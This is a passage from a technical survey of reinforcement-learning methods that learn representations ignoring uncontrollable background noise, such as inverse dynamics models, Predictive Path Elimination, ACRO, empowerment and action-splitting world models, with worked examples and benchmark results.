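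The paper also gives a bound on value errors, but the proof assumes that distances between content vectors already approximate the bisimulation metric, which is what needs to be shown. T2RD's results are therefore evidence that an encoder can learn to ignore unfamiliar backgrounds when someone chooses suitable alterations in advance. Unsuitable alterations can make the encoder discard information the task requires. For example, if a robot has to tell ice from gravel by texture, a filter that scrambles textures trains the encoder to ignore that difference.

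## Keeping only what the agent can control

An agent's actions affect the robot but not a background video, and this difference can be detected without reward. Several methods therefore keep only what the agent's actions influence, which is the control reading of $s$ in the exogenous block MDP. These methods can train an encoder before the agent has found any reward, when a metric loss provides almost no training signal.

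### Predicting the action between two observations

One-step inverse dynamics, the simplest of these methods, trains the encoder by predicting the action taken between two consecutive observations. The encoder can then discard the ducks, but also much of the agent's own state.

Suppose the encoder labels the positions on the park path A, B, C, repeating in that order. Away from the ends of the path, "forward" always changes A to B, B to C or C to A, and "back" does the reverse. Three labels are then enough to predict every action perfectly, even though positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 all share the label A. *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with a grid. It also describes a shortcut: if the image shows the last action, for example through a brake light, the encoder can read that display and ignore everything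 else.

Efroni and colleagues prove that this over-abstraction can stop an agent from exploring, even if every move succeeds and every episode starts in the same place. For example, suppose two rooms each have stairs to their own cellar. No room leads to both cellars, so the loss doesn't penalise the encoder for merging them. If it does merge them, an agent trying to reach the merged state will find a route to one cellar and may never visit the other.

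### Naming the path behind an observation

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), predicts the whole sequence of actions that led to an observation. It calls a sequence fixed in advance a path, and it tries to keep one path for each state the agent can reach at each time step. To move from one time step to the next, it does the following:

1. Extend every path kept so far by every possible action.
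2. Run many episodes, each along a randomly chosen path, and store the final observation with the path.
3. Train a classifier $f(v\mid x)$ to give the probability that path $v$ led to observation $x$.
4. For every pair of paths $i$ and $j$, compute the gap, which is the average of $|f(i\mid x)-f(j\mid x)|$ over the stored observations.
5. Eliminate one path of any pair whose gap is at most $5/8$ divided by the number of paths.

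Suppose two kept paths and two actions give four extended paths. Paths 1 and 2 end in the same state, while paths 3 and 4 end in two others. Given an image of the shared state, a perfect classifier assigns paths 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. Given any other image, it assigns both 0, so the gap between their probabilities is 0 for every image.

For paths 1 and 3, half of the images show the shared state, where the two probabilities differ by 0.5. A quarter show the end of path 3, where they differ by 1, and a quarter show the end of path 4, where both are 0. The gap is

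$$0.5\times0.5+0.25\times1+0.25\times0=0.5.$$

The threshold is $0.625/4\approx0.156$, so PPE eliminates path 2 and keeps the other three. The gap between 0.156 and 0.5 allows for errors in the classifier.

The ducks play no part in this, because the agent chose its path before the episode began and the ducks behave the same way on every path. Their probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels, which leaves

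$$P(v\mid x)=\frac{P(\phi^*(x)\mid v)}{\sum_{v'}P(\phi^*(x)\mid v')}.$$

This argument fails if the policy reacts to the ducks, because a duck in the image would then be evidence about the agent's actions. PPE therefore uses only fixed action sequences. The trained classifier also serves as an encoder, because images of the same state get the same path probabilities.

### What PPE guarantees and what it solved

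With $S$ controllable states, $A$ actions, $H$ time steps and a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate classifiers, PPE succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ using a number of episodes of order

$$S^2A^2H\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|\,SAH}{\delta}.$$

For the park, with 10 positions and 2 actions, $S^2A^2$ is 400. For an algorithm with the same form of bound that counted all 10.5 million latent states, it would be $4.4\times10^{14}$. The noise can still affect the bound indirectly, since recognising a position in cluttered images may take a richer set of classifiers, but $|\mathcal F|$ enters the bound only through its logarithm.

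The guarantee requires nearly deterministic movement. For each state and action, the transition probabilities may differ from those of a deterministic model by a total of at most $1/(4SH)$. With $S = 10$ positions and $H = 10$ steps, this is 0.0025, so a move can end in the wrong place at most about once in 800 attempts. A park where "forward" works 80% of the time is far outside this limit. The noise can be arbitrarily random.

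Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock, where the agent has to choose the correct one of 10 actions at each of $H$ steps to earn the full reward at the end. A random sequence succeeds once in $10^H$ attempts. The observation mixes the state with $H$ noise bits, each flipping with probability 0.1 per step. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, failed even at 5 steps within 500,000 episodes, and with an exploration bonus it solved only the 5- and 10-step locks. HOMER, one-step inverse dynamics and DBC failed at every length.

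A two-step version of the lock shows why inverse dynamics failed. Even without exogenous noise, inverse dynamics never learned an accurate decoder, because it tended to merge two states that it should have kept apart. It ignored noise reasonably well, and adding 100 noise dimensions lowered its accuracy only mildly.

In the grid world with drifting ellipses, PPE compared about 200,000 pairs of paths. With 200,000 episodes per time step, it no longer merged any paths that led to different states. With 500,000, only 56 pairs that led to the same state remained unmerged. These are strong results on small problems, but a walker's pose varies continuously, so PPE cannot keep a separate path for every pose.

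### Looking several steps ahead

Multi-step inverse models apply the same idea to recorded data. They predict the action $a_t$ from the observation at that time and another one $k$ steps later:

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb E\big[\log P\big(a_t\mid\phi(x_t),\phi(x_{t+k})\big)\big].$$

The labels A, B and C are no longer enough to predict the agent's first action. If the agent starts at position 4 and has the same label three steps later, it is then at position 1 or 7. Its first action was therefore either "back" or "forward", but which one can't be determined from the labels. An encoder that distinguishes the positions predicts the action with certainty.

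*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) uses this objective in a method called AC-State. The proof first shows that the best prediction depends only on the controllable state, then that the objective forces the encoder to separate any two controllable states that differ. In one test, a third of the actions sent the agent back to the corner of a maze. Random actions failed to explore the maze, but exploration planned with AC-State reached every part of it.

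*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) found gaps in this guarantee. The required number of steps $k$ can be much larger than the original analysis stated, and no $k$ is enough if the dynamics are periodic, meaning that a state can recur only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps. The paper proposes adding a second loss that requires the next latent state to be predictable from the current one and the action. With both losses, the encoder provably succeeds for a very general class of exogenous block MDPs.

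Islam and colleagues adapted the multi-step objective to continuous states and stored images. Their method, ACRO, trains the encoder first, then freezes it while an offline algorithm learns the policy. On 12 datasets of simulated robots without added distractors, ACRO's average score was 416, compared with 288 for one-step inverse dynamics and 364 for the best alternative, an agent that trains its encoder with the critic's loss and data augmentation.

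ACRO also stayed ahead in three harder settings: a new background image in each episode, a new background video in each episode, and a grid of nine robots, only one of which the agent controls. The changing videos were the hardest for most methods. The comparison included contrastive methods but didn't test ACRO against methods that use a metric loss or self-prediction.

Islam and colleagues give another reason to discard noise completely, since keeping part of it can be worse than keeping all or none. For example, an encoder might record whether a lamp is lit but not whether it blinks or stays as it is. If the critic's estimates depend on whether the lamp is lit, its training target depends on whether the lamp will be lit next, and therefore on the blinking. The critic cannot represent that target, and standard convergence proofs for offline learning assume that it can.

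An encoder trained this way can keep more than the agent's own body. In a grid world where the agent could push or pull a block, ACRO's representation included the positions of both the agent and the block. Similarly, when a robot hand reaches for an object, the object's position helps to predict the hand's movements. One-step prediction doesn't require the object's position, because two consecutive hand positions already reveal the action.

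### How the data affect the encoder

ACRO's results depend heavily on who collected the data. The table shows scores for three versions of the method, each averaged over five runs.

| The encoder learns to predict the action from | Random actions | Buffer of a partly trained agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image and one up to 15 steps later (ACRO) | 83 | 229 | 526 |
| Current image and the next one | 95 | 241 | 188 |
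| Current image only | 0.5 | 229 | 497 |

On expert data, using the current image alone worked nearly as well as ACRO. Islam and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent if a single deterministic, exo-free policy collected all the data, because the current state already determines that policy's actions. On random data, the second image was essential, but taking it from more than one step ahead did not help. ACRO did not clearly beat both simpler versions on any dataset, but it also did not fail on any, which is the best argument for using it.

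The invariance proof for these models also requires an exo-free policy, meaning one whose actions don't depend on the exogenous noise. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* reports that AC-State's representation no longer filters out the noise if the policy that collected the data depended on it even partly.

Correlation can also mislead other methods of detecting control. Suppose a hidden cause has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's action and a distractor each equal this cause plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot's next position equals the action plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The action then has a correlation of 0.99 with the distractor but only 0.71 with the robot's next position, even though it affects only the robot. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) uses a similar construction to show that passive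 data can rank a distractor above a controllable variable.

As an experiment, the agent records 80 trajectories with a simple probing policy and 80 with random actions. Choosing actions this way breaks any link between the hidden cause and the action. A statistical test then compares how much each observed variable changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps in the two sets, and the agent keeps only the variables whose changes differ between them.

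In 11 of 12 settings, with up to 100 distractors, the method matched the return of an agent that received only the true state variables. In the hardest version of a reaching task, SAC scored 8 with all the variables, 907 with the selected ones and 925 with the true ones. But in one walker setting, Liu and colleagues report that selection lowered the return from 902 to 792. The method needs observations in which each number always represents the same thing. A pixel can show the robot at one moment and the background at the next, so images would first need an encoder.

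### Empowerment

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* avoids stored data by training the agent to act in ways that reveal what it controls. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about from a starting state $s_0$:

$$\mathcal E(s_0)=\max_{p(z\mid s_0)} I(Z;S^+\mid s_0).$$

Here $Z$ is a skill, one of several policies the agent can follow, $S^+$ is a future state, and $I$ is mutual information. If four skills reliably lead to four different places, the outcome reveals which skill the agent used, and the mutual information is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If two of them lead to the same place, it is at most $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits. The ducks add no mutual information because no skill changes where they swim.

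To estimate this quantity, a network predicts the skill from encodings of the first and last states. The forward encoder groups starting states that offer the same control over the future, and the backward encoder groups final states that the agent reaches in the same ways. If a door is locked or open at random when the agent arrives, the backward encoder can merge the two cases, but the forward encoder should separate them because an open door gives the agent more options.

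The theory shows that at least one optimal set of skills ignores the noise. Other optimal sets may react to it, so the proof of invariance also assumes that the agent prefers policies that depend on the state as little as possible. The backward encoder provably keeps everything relevant to control if the controllable dynamics are deterministic and any two states can be reached from some common state in the same number of steps. If the dynamics are random, even the two encoders together can miss some of this information.

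The experiments added time-correlated Gaussian noise to a maze, a four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen seen through images. The representations varied at least 1,000 times more with the control-relevant variables than with the noise, although they weren't explicitly trained to ignore it. Agents that learned from the frozen representation also earned more reward than agents that learned directly from the noisy observations. This was an easy test, because the reward comparison didn't include other trained encoders and Gaussian noise is simpler than real footage.

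### World models that separate the effects of actions

The world model in *CF-JEPA* splits its latent state, the encoder's 192 outputs, into a controllable part, $z^c$, with 128 outputs and an uncontrollable part, $z^u$, with 64. The model predicts the next value of each part from its current value, and only the prediction for $z^c$ uses the action. One extra loss trains $z^c$ to encode information about the action, and another trains $z^u$ not to. A further loss spreads the latent vectors out to prevent collapse. The agent receives an image of its goal and searches for actions that bring $z^c$ close to the goal's encoding.

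The distractors were coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image and never covered the task. The table gives success rates for CF-JEPA and two related models, LeWM and SMWM. LeWM has no action-prediction loss, and SMWM applies one to the entire latent state.

| Task | Distractors | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Reacher | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
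| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 64 | – | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Moving between two rooms | 0 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Moving between two rooms | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Moving between two rooms | 32 | – | 0.46 | 0.82 |

With two distractors, predicting actions was enough on the block and room tasks, and the split added almost nothing. The split helped on Reacher, where the arm is thin and fills little of the image, and on the other tasks once there were many distractors. On clean images, however, both models that predict actions did much worse than LeWM on Reacher and the block task.

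In a fourth task, a robot arm moved a cube, and SMWM and CF-JEPA both handled 128 distractors. This is weak evidence about perception, because the controller needed only the encoding of the goal, and hiding the whole scene didn't change the success rate. In a reaching task where the arm's position did matter, CF-JEPA came within 2 cm of the target in 35% of attempts with 16 distractors, compared with 22% for SMWM.

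Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, isolate the effect of actions by subtraction. Let $\Delta(z,a)$ be the change in the latent state that a model predicts for action $a$. The effect specific to that action is

$$u(z,a)=\Delta(z,a)-\frac1{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}\Delta(z,a').$$

Suppose a model predicts changes of 4, 5 and 6 for "left", "stay" and "right", where a passing duck contributes 5 whatever the agent does. Subtracting the mean over the three actions leaves $-1$, 0 and 1. Anything that adds the same amount for every action cancels exactly, even in an untrained model. For continuous actions, the method averages over 16 sampled actions, and the cancellation is still exact.

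In the video game *Freeway*, the player crosses ten lanes of traffic. A linear probe on $u$ explained 80% to 88% of the variation in the player's movement and none of the variation in the traffic. The full latent state still contained the traffic, so the subtraction separates the distractor without removing it from the encoder. The subtraction also works on frozen models. In RePo and TIA models trained with video backgrounds, probes of the raw predicted changes explained at most 5% of the variation in the action's effect, compared with 19% to 52% after subtraction.

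The evidence for better control is weaker. In a grid world with 10 to 60 distractor cells, the new model reached its goals 92% to 93% of the time, while a standard model fell to 57%. But Li and colleagues attribute this gain to splitting the predictor into action-dependent and action-independent parts, not to the subtraction. On DeepMind Control tasks, the method did not improve control, even with four times the training and 32 times the planning.

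When the distractors moved with the agent's actions, every version's success rate in the grid world fell to 55–57%. The sliding clouds in *Sonic the Hedgehog* would cause the same problem.

### Goals and traffic lights

The main objection to this approach is that something the agent can't control, such as a traffic light, may determine the reward. Under random driving, the light doesn't help predict actions, so an encoder can discard it. Recordings of a skilled driver would help, because braking at red lights makes the light useful for predicting actions. But from the same recordings, the encoder would also learn to keep a billboard that the driver slowed down to read.

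Reacher easy has the same structure, because the agent can't move the randomly placed target but the target's position determines the reward. On the version with moving distractors, Freed and colleagues report a score of 930 for VIBES and 598 for HRSSM, the best earlier method. VIBES without its adversary scored 925, so the adversary doesn't explain the lead.

Freed and colleagues hypothesise that many existing methods represent the target poorly because they emphasise what the agent's actions influence, whereas VIBES has to keep everything that predicts the reward. Their results don't test this directly. HRSSM and DreamerV3 also learn to predict rewards, and DreamerV3 scored only 332. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, six of seven agents had trouble with this task even with a plain background, although all seven learned from rewards. The target may be hard to detect or to connect with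 the reward. Probing each encoder for the target's position would show whether that information is missing.

Whether a test for controllable variables keeps the target also depends on how the observation describes it. The suite's exact measurements give the target's position relative to the arm's fingertip, which changes whenever the arm moves, so the test can keep it. Liu and colleagues' method did well on the harder version of the same task. CF-JEPA avoids the problem by receiving the goal as a separate image.

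The reply to the objection is that features learned without a reward can serve many tasks. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* proves that, under the conditions for the backward encoder, the encoder's representation is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the control-relevant state. For example, a robot could learn to reach one point in a room and later another without retraining its encoder.

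This reply doesn't cover the traffic light, because the theorem doesn't apply to rewards that depend on the light. For such rewards, PPE returns to the full observation, which contains both the light and the ducks, so the policy has to learn from the reward which of the two to ignore.
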